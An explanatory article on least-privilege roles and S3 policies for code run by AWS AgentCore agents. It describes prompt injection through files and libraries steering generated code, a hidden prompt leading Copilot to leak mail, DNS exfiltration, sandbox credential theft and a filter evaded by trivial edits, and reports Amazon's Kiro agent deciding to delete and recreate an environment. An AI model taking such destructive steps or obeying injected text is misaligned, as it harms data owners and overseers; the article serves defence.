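# Least-Privilege Execution Roles and Scoped Storage Access for Code Run by AI Agents

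## What can code written by an AI agent reach, and why limit it?

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and then carries out the model's tool requests until the task is complete. Many agents have a code interpreter, a tool that runs code the model has just written. Running unreviewed code on an ordinary company machine is dangerous, so the interpreter usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs, and a cloud provider usually hosts it. The code often needs files, so someone has to give it permission to fetch them, and any other code that ends up in the same sandbox can use that permission too.

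Suppose a sales manager uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a summary by region. The application puts the file into cloud storage and passes the request to the agent. The model writes thirty lines of Python, which the code interpreter runs to fetch the spreadsheet, add up the columns and save a report next to it. Nobody reads the Python before it runs, which is much of what makes the agent convenient.

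Most of the public evidence on how this can go wrong concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock AgentCore service hosts agents and includes a tool called Code Interpreter. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, the tool handles formats including CSV and Excel, and code can run for 15 minutes by default, extendable to eight hours. A developer can send a file of up to 100 MB with the request, while larger files, up to 5 GB, go through Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. Code that analyzes a modest spreadsheet could therefore receive it with the request and need no access to storage. The reasons to grant access are large files and results that people want to find in storage afterwards.

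### Which identity acts at each step

S3 is an object storage service that keeps files as objects in named containers called buckets. The first part of an object's name, its prefix, works like a folder, so objects whose names begin with "reports/" act like files in a reports folder.

A program must request an object under some identity. On AWS that is normally a role, which AWS defines as "an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials". These credentials are short-lived keys, and anyone who holds them can act as the role until they expire. An execution role is the role that running code uses to make its requests. The spreadsheet job involves two execution roles and the manager's own login.

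| Step | What makes the request | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| The manager uploads the file and asks for a report | The manager's browser | The manager's login to the application |
| The agent sends the task to the model | The agent program | The agent's execution role |
| The model returns Python | The model | None |
| The agent starts a sandbox session and submits the Python | The agent program | The agent's execution role |
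| The Python reads the spreadsheet and writes the report | The generated code | The code interpreter's execution role |

The model has no cloud identity. It takes in text and returns text, and whatever follows happens under the agent's role or the code's.

The agent's role needs permission to call the model. The sample policy in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* grants this and permission to write logs, but the developer has to add permission to use a code interpreter. AWS's *Get started with AgentCore Code Interpreter* provides a policy for this. It allows nine actions on every code interpreter in the account's region, including creating and deleting them, although an agent that only runs code just needs to start, use and stop a session. The policy suits a developer who is trying out the tool, but it is far too broad for a working agent's role.

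The role the code runs under matters most here. AWS's *Using Terminal Commands with an execution role* gives an example similar to the spreadsheet job, in which the sandbox copies a script from a bucket, runs it, and saves the output to a folder in the same bucket. The sandbox's role can read and write objects in that one bucket. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the sandbox can obtain the role's temporary credentials. It can do so under any network setting.

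According to *AWS AgentCore*, by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, anyone who can invoke a custom code interpreter with its own execution role can in effect use that role. When the code requests a file, S3 checks the role's permissions, not those of the person who invoked it. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll files could therefore read them through the agent if the role has access. AWS advises developers to give the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the tool already have.

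### Least privilege for a program that does not exist yet

The principle of least privilege is much older than cloud computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave it its classic form as one of eight design principles. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is that this limits the damage from "an accident or error". It also helps with audits, because only the few programs that hold a misused privilege need checking. The argument is mostly about accidents, so it suits AI agents, whose mistakes can do as much harm as attackers.

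AWS repeats the rule for AgentCore and advises special care because language models can generate arbitrary code, but its own examples are looser than the rule. The job in the worked example needs to read one script and write to one folder, but its role can read and write everything in the bucket. Code running under that role could replace the script that the next session will fetch and run. AWS describes the same bucket-wide grant as "properly scoped", which is accurate if the bucket exists for this one job and holds nothing else of value.

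Writing a tight policy is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. On an Android phone, a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks the permissions it needs from the operating system's list and shows them to the user at installation. A reviewer can read the app's code and check whether it needs them all. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no developer choosing permissions for a fixed set of tasks and no code for a reviewer to check them against. The agent works from a plain-language request, which can change partway through.

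In their example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, so the least set of privileges is easy to write down. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. Wiping the agent's memory and working out a new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, whatever works out the new policy will also see text written by outsiders, and that text may distort the policy.

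This objection has less force for the sales report than for a general assistant. When an agent does one job every month, its developer knows where the input and output are stored, so a fixed role is enough, whatever Python the agent writes. A fixed role for a general assistant would have to cover every file that any user might ask about. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, expect hand-written, static policies to become inadequate quickly in such settings. They propose a short-lived agent for each task, which receives only the data for that task and is removed when the task ends.

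Rules on individual tool calls work best for tools with a definite meaning, such as one that sends an email. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for writing such rules, which cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% in one evaluation while the agents stayed useful. But these rules barely constrain a code interpreter, because a call to run code can do almost anything. Cloud permissions work better here because each request the code sends to the storage service names one action on one object, which the service can allow or refuse.

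### How the code turns harmful

Prompt injection can change what the model writes. Somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls the indirect form, where the instructions arrive through files or tool responses, the primary threat to coding agents.

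Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that instructions in a CSV file could alter the Python an agent wrote for the code interpreter (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries*, 2026). The attack depended on the agent copying the file's contents into the model's prompt. Newer models are still vulnerable to hidden instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, two researchers at the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that text hidden in a third-party library could lead the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to run hostile code, with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

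Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that training models to ignore any instruction they find in data would be enough to prevent attacks, and their reasons seem right. Agents are useful partly because they act on what they find. An agent that reads one GitLab issue, notices that it depends on another and summarises both has helped the user by following a lead in its data. An attack differs in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and both are hard for a machine to judge. Even a model that obeyed no instruction in a file would still have to use the file, and could copy a poisoned value into its code.

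Harm can also come from the software that generated code loads. BeyondTrust counts more than 270 third-party packages in AgentCore's Code Interpreter, including pandas and numpy, which Python programs routinely use to handle tables and numbers. It raises the possibility that an attacker could tamper with one of these packages. The package would then run under the code's role as soon as the manager's script loaded it, even if nothing was wrong with the user's request, the model or the spreadsheet.

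A model can also make mistakes or go further than anyone asked, for instance by looking for another route after a service refuses a request. The best-known case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechTarget, a trade news site, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and linked AI tools to at least two outages inside AWS. Amazon disputed parts of this. It acknowledged only one outage in December, which affected a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed a misconfigured role. AWS told The Stack, another technology news site, that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that this was "not an AI autonomy issue". The dispute hardly matters for setting permissions, because even by Amazon's account the role allowed more than the people responsible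 for it had intended.

A storage request with valid credentials looks the same whether a hidden instruction, a bad package or an honest mistake produced it. Screening prompts does not catch bad packages, and vetting packages does not catch mistakes, but a limit on the role's permissions applies in all three cases.

### Isolation, identity and network

Three separate barriers limit the damage that code written by an AI agent can do. The sandbox isolates the code from the host machine and from other customers. The role limits what the code can do in other cloud services. The network setting limits where it can send data. AgentCore has three network settings. Public mode allows internet access, AWS describes Sandbox mode as giving access only to S3, and VPC mode places the tool in a virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS that the customer controls. Zhang and colleagues argue for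 using several layers together because, they say, no current defence for language-model agents comes with a formal guarantee.

Each AgentCore sandbox is its own small virtual machine, and the BeyondTrust researchers who tested it praised AWS for the strength of that isolation. But their test role could list the account's buckets and read their contents, so code that never left its virtual machine still obtained a file of dummy customer records and another of dummy passwords and keys. Stronger isolation would not have prevented this, because the role allowed the access.

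AWS had advertised Sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access", but the sandbox could still look up internet names, which turns a web address into a numerical one, and the researchers used those lookups to carry data out. AWS withdrew a first fix in November 2025 and decided the next month to change its documentation instead. It closed the channel in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published. One security executive, Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, concluded in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that "perimeter controls are architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. That seems too strong, since AWS did eventually close this leak. Still, what leaked in the meantime depended entirely on the role, and even a sealed network would not stop the code from deleting or overwriting whatever the role lets it change.

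Even a carefully limited role can be insufficient on its own. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which the attacker sent a user a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot about the message, it searched for private information, such as emails, and encoded what it found in an innocent-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. They class this partly as a breach of least privilege, because Copilot searched without checking that the user wanted it to. But an assistant that summarises mail has to be able to read it, and permission to read data doesn't control where the data goes afterwards.

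Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the missing property confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. In 1975 they judged that systems able to enforce such restrictions on information were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the problem is still open for language models because a model mixes together everything it reads. The only safe assumption is that each output inherits the restrictions on every input, so everything is soon labeled secret and the labels become useless. Limiting the sandbox's network access is a cruder substitute that reduces the ways data can leave without tracking the data.

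## How do the permissions of an execution role reach the code?

Once the developer of the sales-report agent attaches an execution role to the interpreter, AWS automatically supplies the role's temporary credentials. When the Python code requests the spreadsheet from S3, the request is signed with those credentials, so the developer never has to put a password or key into the sandbox.

### From the role to the running code

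An AWS role has two parts. Its permissions policy lists what the role may do, such as reading objects in the sales bucket, and its trust policy lists who may assume the role. For a code interpreter's role, AWS's *Resource and session management* gives a trust policy that lists only the AgentCore service, not the manager or the agent.

The service may take on the role only when it is acting for the customer's own account and for an AgentCore resource in one particular region. The account condition prevents other AgentCore customers from using the role through the shared service. AWS leaves out the region condition in its storage example, so the role there works for AgentCore resources in any region of the account.

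The developer attaches an execution role to the interpreter when creating it, by specifying the role alongside the network setting. In the storage example, a later request to start a session includes the interpreter's identifier and a time limit but no role, so the session uses the interpreter's role no matter who starts it. Agents hosted on AgentCore have the same limitation. AWS notes that a hosted agent's execution role covers everything the agent does, and that the hosting configuration can't narrow it for a single request.

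When a session starts, AgentCore takes on the role and delivers temporary credentials to the session's virtual machine, as BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains. Programs in the machine fetch the credentials from the metadata service at a local address. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, has distributed credentials this way for years.

When the manager's script requests the spreadsheet, its AWS library fetches the credentials, signs the request and sends it to S3. S3 checks the role's permissions policy and returns the file. The model could write the script without any information about the credentials.

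The metadata service can't tell that script from anything else in the machine, hence AWS's warning that any code there can get the credentials.

AWS published this warning because of Sonrai Security's report *Sandboxed to Compromised*. The report describes a filter that rejected code if the text mentioned the metadata service's address. Trivial changes to the code got past it. Such a filter is a weak barrier because it can't determine from a program's text everything the program will do when it runs. AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for not giving their roles excessive privileges. It then added the page with the warning to its developer guide.

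The reply is fair about the mechanism, since a script that signs its own storage requests must have the keys. But AWS had advertised Sandbox mode as complete isolation, so before the page appeared, a customer could easily have assumed that it also kept the credentials out of reach.

### What a session token prevents

AWS has since closed off one route to the credentials. Many web programs fetch an address that a user gives them, for instance to preview a link. If the program doesn't check the address, an outsider can give it the metadata service's local address and read the credentials in the reply. This attack is called server-side request forgery, and agents are prone to it because many have a tool for fetching web pages.

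According to the security company Trend Micro, the newer version of the metadata service requires a program to first send a PUT request, a type that web programs normally use for uploads, to get a session token. The program can't retrieve credentials without the token. A request-forgery flaw usually lets an outsider choose the address but not the type of request, so the outsider can't get a token.

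According to haitmg.pl, a personal blog, new agents have accepted only token-based requests by default since 14 February 2026. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes the setting that requires this on a hosted agent, and Trend Micro advises customers to make sure it is on. Anyone with an older agent should probably check the setting.

The token doesn't hinder code already in the sandbox, because that code can send any type of request, including the one that obtains a token. In a haitmg.pl test run inside a machine that could not reach outside websites, the metadata service refused an old-style request but issued a token when the code requested one.

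BeyondTrust's test of AgentCore's browser tool, which lets an agent operate a web browser, shows the limits of the protection. A web page open in that browser couldn't get a token, because browsers block pages from sending this type of request to another address unless the address permits it. The researchers still obtained the credentials, because they controlled the browser itself and the rules for pages didn't apply to them. So the token helps protect against hostile web content, but not against a person or program that already controls the machine.

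### Whose permissions the code uses

Because the code acts with the interpreter's role, an employee may be able to read payroll files through an agent. Sonrai Security pointed out in its first post, in 2025, that the employee can do this without the agent if they have permission to start a session and submit code. Sonrai added in its second post that the role's credentials also work outside the sandbox, where the network setting doesn't limit them.

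An administrator reviewing access can easily miss who can use the role. The role's trust policy names only the AgentCore service, so the administrator has to check the permissions of every identity in the account to find those that can invoke an interpreter with this role attached. Sonrai calls an invocation "effectively an unlogged (by default) role assumption", because AWS records these calls only if the customer turns on logging.

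BeyondTrust's 2026 survey found that four parts of AgentCore each run in their own small virtual machine with a metadata service, and that each can have an execution role.

| Component | What it does | Execution role | What a caller needs to get code or commands into the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Hosts an agent that the customer has built | Required | Permission to run shell commands in it |
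| Harness | Runs an agent that AWS manages, on top of Runtime | Required | The same permission |
| Code Interpreter | Runs submitted code | Optional | Permission to start a session and submit code |
| Browser | Runs a web browser for an agent | Optional | Permission to start a session and connect to the browser's controls |

The most surprising of these is the permission to run shell commands. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, it arrived in March 2026 so that customers could run tests, builds and deployments without using the model. The commands run with full administrator rights on the same machine as the agent. BeyondTrust points out that they bypass both the model and any safety checks the customer built into the agent. Someone with this permission can therefore read the credentials of an agent's role without sending the agent a message.

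Any policy that grants all AgentCore actions includes the permission to run commands directly, and so does AWS's ready-made full-access policy. AWS recommends withholding this permission from anyone who doesn't need it, but it also tells people who use AgentCore through its web console to attach the full-access policy. An employee who follows those instructions just to look at an agent's settings may therefore be able to act as the agent.

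Two things limit the danger. The caller must already have an identity in the customer's account with the right permissions, so an insider or an intruder with a stolen login could use this to gain more rights, but it doesn't give outsiders a way in from the internet. The commands also work only on agents that identify their callers by AWS identity, and are rejected by agents that check web login tokens.

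Under a rule that AWS repeats for hosted agents, a role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke it. This works well when all those people have the same rights. When they don't, the role can have only the rights they all share. For example, if three regional managers may each read only their own region's folder, a single role that follows the rule can't read any of the three folders.

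It also seems better to apply the rule only to people, not to programs. In the sales example, the agent's role has less storage access than the interpreter it invokes, which breaks the rule if it covers programs. Giving the agent's role the same access would satisfy the rule but make the system less safe, because a second machine would then hold storage credentials. Nobody should be able to get data through the tool that they couldn't get without it, and the agent should be the only program that can invoke it.

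### Who can attach a role

In the cases above, the interpreter already existed and its role was fixed, but someone who can create a new interpreter can choose its role. AWS controls this choice with a separate permission, PassRole, which lets a person pass a particular role to a service. To use a role this way, a person needs PassRole for it, permission to create an interpreter and permission to run code in it.

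In BeyondTrust's comparison of the two routes, using an existing interpreter takes fewer permissions, but the attacker has to know its identifier and gets only the role it already has. Creating a new one takes more permissions but lets the attacker look for the most powerful role available. It also works in an account that has no interpreter yet.

The trust policy does little to narrow the choice. AgentCore's components all assume roles under the same service name, so a role that trusts the service for one purpose trusts it for the others. The trust policy AWS prescribes includes a region condition, but it matches any AgentCore resource in the account and region.

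Suppose a company has a refund agent whose role can read the customer database. The company's developers wrote and reviewed the agent's code, and no other code has ever run with that role. A developer with PassRole for the role then creates a code interpreter and attaches the role to it. AgentCore accepts this because the role trusts AgentCore. Any code the developer submits can then read the customer database without going through the refund agent's checks. A developer could also do this by accident, by picking the role from a list because it already has the access that a new tool needs.

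For this reason, BeyondTrust advises customers to list every role that trusts AgentCore and check who has PassRole for each. It says most accidental paths of this kind come from PassRole grants broader than the deployment needs, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because deployment tools create many roles, and an administrator who wants the tools to keep working is tempted to let them pass any role.

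### Blocking access from above

An ordinary AWS policy belongs to an identity and lists what that identity can do. For a sensitive resource, it's often easier to write a resource-based policy, which belongs to the resource and lists who can use it. In 2025, Sonrai complained that no part of AgentCore supported resource-based policies. It wanted them for code interpreters, so that a developer could make an interpreter available to only one agent.

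AWS has partly addressed the complaint. Runtime had resource-based policies by mid-December 2025, according to Classmethod's *I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. Memory, which stores what agents remember between sessions, got them in March 2026. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now lists Runtime, Memory and Gateway (which connects agents to tools), but it still does not list Code Interpreter, the component Sonrai complained about.

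Even where these policies exist, a list of approved callers may not be enough. AWS's general rule is that either kind of policy can grant access, so a person whose own permissions allow a request may get through even if the resource's policy doesn't mention them. For Runtime, AWS adds that a policy on the agent, if there is one, must allow the request. An explicit denial in either policy always overrides an allow, so the dependable approach is to deny everyone except the intended caller.

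For code interpreters, customers have to make that denial at the level of the whole organisation, which in AWS is a group of accounts. A service control policy sets limits that no identity in the member accounts can exceed. Sonrai gives an example that stops every identity except one agent's role from using a particular interpreter. BeyondTrust gives a similar policy that denies permission to run shell commands, with a short list of exceptions. Companies that don't need code interpreters can forbid anyone to create them. Sonrai suggests combining this ban with fixed functions that do the storage work for the agent.

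These policies are effective but awkward to use. Only the people who manage the organisation can write them, so a developer who creates an interpreter for one project has to ask a central team to lock it down. The policy also has to name the interpreter and the approved role, and both may change whenever someone redeploys the project. Sonrai expects that many developers won't bother, and that seems right.

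In November 2026 AWS added resource control policies for AgentCore. These are also organisation-wide, but they restrict access to the organisation's resources, including requests from outside it, whereas a service control policy restricts the organisation's own identities. AWS describes them as a way to apply the same limits to all of a customer's AgentCore resources, a description that would include code interpreters. They should help a central team that wants one rule for everything, but they don't give the individual developer the policy on a single interpreter that Sonrai asked for.

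### Two flaws in the Python kit

The paths described so far need no software bug, but AWS has also fixed two bugs that let outsiders run commands in the sandbox. Both were in the AgentCore Python software development kit, which developers use to build agents. A helper function in the kit installs Python packages in the interpreter's sandbox by building a command from a list of package names, and in both cases a specially crafted name could change that command.

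AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a security bulletin of 17 June, covers versions of the kit from 1.1.3 to just before 1.6.1. The helper checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters, so a crafted name could send the installer to an outsider's package server or expose files from the sandbox. BeyondTrust's researchers found that such a name could also run an attacker's commands, and they then read the role's temporary credentials. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1.

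The stricter rule also had a gap. Python package names can carry an optional suffix that selects extra features, and BeyondTrust got commands past the new check by putting them in that suffix. AWS published *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) on 23 July, covering every version before 1.18.1, which contains the fix. Customers who had upgraded to 1.6.1 in June because of the first bulletin therefore still had a vulnerable kit five weeks later.

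BeyondTrust published its account of both flaws on 28 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports from it that an attacker could reach the credentials only if three conditions held together:

- The application passed text that the attacker could influence to the installation helper.
- It used a vulnerable version of the kit.
- Its code interpreter was a custom one with an execution role attached.

The text could come from a user who types a package name, a document that the agent reads, or the list of required packages in somebody else's code repository. AWS rated the severity of both flaws at 7.3 out of 10 on the older version of the standard scale and 8.4 on the newer one. The virtual machine's isolation held, so the attacker's commands ran only inside the sandbox, but the execution role's permissions determined what those commands could do to resources outside it.

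The flaw matters most for applications that restrict what code runs in the sandbox. A code interpreter is meant to run arbitrary code, so if an agent runs whatever Python the model writes, an attacker who can influence the model's output may not need the flaw. But a developer might run only reviewed scripts and let users choose which packages to install, assuming that a package name is harmless text. Because of the flaw, that name could run as a command. An application that screened the model's code but not the names of the packages it needed had the same gap.

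AWS advises customers to upgrade or, if they can't, to avoid passing untrusted or model-generated package names to the helper. For the first flaw, it suggested a fixed list of approved packages. Following that advice limits an agent that meets an unfamiliar file format, since it often has to install a package that nobody planned for. The advice is sensible even with the patched version, because AWS has now had to repair the same check twice, and a package with a valid name can still contain hostile code.

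An upgrade removes only the second of the three conditions. The developer chose the third when creating the interpreter, and reversing that choice protects against undiscovered bugs.

### Attaching no role

A code interpreter doesn't need an execution role. Without one, its metadata service has no credentials to give out, and BeyondTrust confirms that the credential theft it describes doesn't work. This finding and AWS's warning about generated code both suggest attaching a role only if the code itself has to call AWS.

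The simplest way to get such an interpreter is to use the one AWS provides in every region where AgentCore is available. AWS's *Resource management* describes it as having the most restrictive options. Sonrai found AWS's command-line program installed in the interpreter's sandbox, but no credentials for it to use. Those who need a custom interpreter, perhaps for its network settings, can create one without a role.

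However, leaving the role out of the deployment code may not have that effect. Many customers describe their systems in code and build them with AWS's Cloud Development Kit. According to AWS's *class CodeInterpreterCustom (construct)*, if the developer names no role, the kit creates one for the interpreter, and the default network setting is public. A new AWS role normally has no permissions until someone grants some, so this isn't dangerous in itself. But the kit also makes it easy to grant an interpreter access to other resources, and a single line added months later can put useful credentials in a sandbox that its developer believes has none. Anyone relying on the absence of a role should check the deployed interpreter.

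If the sandbox has no role, something else has to move the files. In the sales example, the agent program could fetch the spreadsheet under its own role, send it to the sandbox with the Python, and save the report that comes back. This works for files up to 100 MB, the request limit. The agent's role now needs access to the bucket, and its credentials are on the agent's machine, since Runtime and Harness can't run without a role. This is still an improvement if only code the developer wrote runs on that machine. Giving the agent a shell tool there, in addition to the interpreter, removes the benefit.

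A developer can also undo the protection by having the agent pass its own credentials into the sandbox with the code. Sonrai mentions that agents could do this with the ready-made interpreter. It would be worse than attaching a role with few permissions, because the generated code would get all the permissions of the agent's role, which can usually call models and start sessions as well as read files.

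## How can storage access be narrowed to the files a task needs?

When generated code must call S3 itself, the developer attaches an execution role and writes a permissions policy for that role. The policy can be as narrow as one operation on one object, so a developer can tailor it to a regular job like the sales report. But AWS also checks other policies, which can widen or narrow what the code can access.

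### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. It first checks whether any policy that applies to the request denies it, and a single denial is final (AWS, 2025). If none does, it checks whether the required policies allow the request. Six kinds of policy can affect the decision.

| Policy | Belongs to | Can it grant access? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions policy | The role | Yes |
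| Bucket policy | The bucket | Yes |
| Permissions boundary | The role | No, it caps what the role may do |
| Session policy | One session of the role | No, it can only reduce what that session may do |
| Service control policy | Accounts in an organisation | No, it caps what identities in those accounts may do |
| Resource control policy | Accounts in an organisation | No, it caps access to resources in those accounts |

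When the role and the bucket are in the same AWS account, code can normally read an object if either the role's policy or the bucket's policy allows it. Any caps on permissions, such as those set by the organisation, must also allow it. If the role and the bucket are in different accounts, both policies must allow the request.

A reviewer who reads only the role's policy can miss some of the role's access. Suppose a company keeps price lists in a bucket whose policy lets everyone in the organisation read them. Code in the interpreter can read them too, although its role's policy doesn't mention that bucket.

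A permissions boundary helps protect against later mistakes, such as a line of deployment code that adds another bucket to the interpreter's role. If the role's boundary allows access only to the first bucket, the interpreter still can't access the second.

The boundary and any session policy still apply if a bucket's policy grants access to the role by name. Neither applies if the bucket's policy names a particular session of the role, or if it grants access to everyone with a condition that limits it to the role. These forms look similar to a reviewer, but the last two give access that the boundary should have prevented.

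If the owner of a payroll bucket denies access to every identity except the payroll system's role, no interpreter in the account can read the bucket, however broad its role. But the denial also blocks backup jobs and administrators until the owner lists them as exceptions.

### What AWS's example leaves open

In AWS's worked example for Code Interpreter, the session fetches and runs the script `generate_csv.py`, then uploads the result, `generated_data.csv`, to the folder `output_artifacts`.

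The role can read and write the whole bucket, as long as the bucket belongs to the role's own account. The setup instructions tell the developer to create the output folder, but that folder does not appear in the policy.

Suppose one session loads a bad package, which overwrites the script with its own file. When the session ends, its virtual machine disappears, and the cleanup at the end of the example removes the interpreter, but the altered script stays in the bucket. The next session, perhaps for another employee with other data, fetches the script and runs it with fresh credentials, and nothing in the job compares it with the one the developer wrote.

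AWS isolates sessions from each other well, but here the bucket connects them. The altered script could also put itself back each time it runs, so replacing the interpreter wouldn't get rid of it.

Developers who follow the example tend to copy its broad permissions. In *I tried integrating S3 with Code Interpreter built-in tool in Strands Agents*, Jinno (2026) built an agent that analysed 3,475,226 New York taxi rides and saved five result files. Jinno made separate input and output folders, but the role could read, write and list the whole bucket, so the code could have overwritten the data it was analysing. The interpreter also had public internet access. Little was at risk because Jinno had created the bucket for this test and filled it with public data, but the same setup would be a poor choice for customer files.

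### Rewriting the policy

A tighter policy for AWS's example grants each of the three operations separately. Each grant keeps the condition that the bucket belongs to the role's account.

| Permission | Applies to | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` (read) | The object `generate_csv.py` | None |
| `s3:PutObject` (write) | Objects whose names begin with `output_artifacts/` | None |
| `s3:ListBucket` (list) | The bucket | The request asks only for names beginning with `output_artifacts/` |

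The first grant lets the code read the script and nothing else in the bucket, so a compromised session can no longer read other people's spreadsheets or the results of earlier runs. According to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, the same permission also covers fetching an object's metadata, querying its contents and using it as the source of a copy. Reading a particular earlier version of an object requires a separate permission.

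This grant works only if the developer knows the object's exact name in advance, and the sales report's input probably has a new name every month. The developer could change the policy each time, but most would allow a prefix such as `sales-input/` instead. That exposes every spreadsheet in the folder, so it makes sense to move old ones elsewhere once their reports are done. The slash at the end matters because a policy that allows names beginning with `sales` also covers `sales-commissions/`.

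The second grant protects the script, since the code can now write only to the output folder. It breaks jobs that correct their input file in place or save temporary files next to it, but temporary files can go on the sandbox's own disk. Large uploads may need one more permission. S3 accepts a big file in parts, and the write permission covers sending and assembling them but not canceling a failed upload. Without permission to cancel, leftover parts stay in the bucket and AWS charges for them until something else deletes them.

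Code that can read one place and write to another can copy data between them, so anyone with access to the reports folder may end up seeing rows from the original spreadsheet. If that spreadsheet is confidential, only people allowed to read it should have access to the folder. A compromised session could also leave a file there with hidden instructions for the next agent that reads it. No later job should run anything from that folder as code.

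The job in AWS's example doesn't list files, so it doesn't need the third grant. Many other jobs do, for instance to find the newest of several files. Listing can reveal a lot even if no file is opened, because names such as `redundancies-march.xlsx` are informative and one request returns up to 1,000 of them. Seeing the names of all the buckets in an account requires another permission, which BeyondTrust's test role had and a code interpreter rarely needs.

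The list permission applies to the bucket, while read and write permissions apply to objects. A policy that grants listing on the objects in a folder therefore doesn't allow listing, and a developer confused by the denied request may be tempted to allow every action on every resource. The correct policy grants listing on the bucket, with a condition that limits which object names can be listed.

Limiting the list permission to one folder breaks some tools. Many programs first check that a bucket exists and that they can access it. That request needs the list permission but doesn't specify a folder, so S3 denies it. One contributor to AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, saw no workaround for software that checks access this way.

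Removing the list permission entirely has a different drawback. AWS re:Post's *Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* explains that a program with the list permission gets a "not found" error for a missing file, while a program without it gets "access denied". A "not found" error would reveal to the second program which files exist. A model that mistypes a file name therefore gets a misleading "access denied" error, and it may look for another way to the file or tell its user that it needs more permissions.

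When a job's file names are known, it seems best to give the agent the full names and leave out permission to list files. The request to Jinno's agent included the exact location of the taxi data, so the agent's code did not need to search the bucket.

These restrictions apply only to requests that the code signs with the role's credentials. If the code has someone else's credentials, the network setting determines whether it can use them to store data elsewhere.

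### Overwriting and deleting

AWS's example role has no permission to delete, but its write permission lets code replace existing objects as well as create new ones. S3 has no separate permission for replacing. In a bucket with default settings, replacing an object destroys its old contents.

Criminals have used this for ransom. ITPro's *Hackers are turning Amazon S3 bucket encryption against customers* describes a group known as Codefinger, which the security company Halcyon linked to attacks on at least two AWS customers. The group encrypted the victims' data inside their own buckets with keys that only the attackers held, using an S3 option that lets the requester supply the encryption key.

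AWS has since turned that option off by default. *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (AWS, 2026) announced on 6 April that new buckets would reject uploads encrypted with a caller's own key. Existing buckets got the same setting, except in accounts that already held objects encrypted this way. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, customers who need the option must turn it back on, so an interpreter's role should have no permission to change a bucket's encryption settings. The change makes this one method harder, but code with write access can still replace a file with garbage.

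S3 versioning helps owners recover overwritten or deleted objects. When it is on, S3 keeps the earlier version of an object that is replaced, and hides a deleted object behind a delete marker so the owner can restore it. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* notes that versioning is off by default and that AWS charges for every version in full. If an agent rewrites a 5 GB file ten times, the owner pays for eleven versions, or 55 GB, unless a lifecycle rule automatically removes the earlier ones.

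When versioning is on, the ordinary S3 delete permission only lets code add a delete marker, while a second permission lets it permanently delete a particular version. A job that must delete files should get only the first. It also shouldn't get broad S3 permissions, because a role that can perform every S3 action can suspend versioning or write its own lifecycle rule, and either change can cause data loss without a delete request.

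Versioning doesn't stop the attack on the script, because the next session requests `generate_csv.py` by name and gets the newest version, which is the altered one. The developer could prevent this by having the job request a specific, reviewed version, using the separate permission for reading earlier versions, but someone then has to update the job whenever the script changes.

S3 can also block uploads that would replace existing objects. An upload can include a condition that makes it fail if an object with the same name already exists, and a bucket policy can make writes create-only by denying uploads that lack this condition. An explicit denial is needed because, within one account, either the role's policy or the bucket policy can allow an upload on its own. A role like the one in the worked example is already allowed to upload without the condition. The first sample policy in AWS's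 *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* would not restrict such a role, because it allows uploads that include the condition but doesn't deny the rest. The second sample does use a denial, but for a different condition.

Another condition lets a program replace an object only if it supplies a fingerprint of the current contents. This keeps two programs from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but it does little to stop hostile code that can read the object, because that code can look up the fingerprint first.

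With create-only writing, AWS's example would fail on its second run because it always uploads its result under the same name, so the developer would have to add a date or a random number to the name. The steps that send the parts of a large upload can't carry the condition, so the policy has to exempt them and check only the final step. The same page says that copies into the bucket fail under such a policy, but this is probably out of date, since AWS News' *Amazon S3 adds conditional write functionality to copy operations* (2025) reports that copies accept the condition too. The role also can't have permission to delete, or the code could delete the old object and create a new one under its name.

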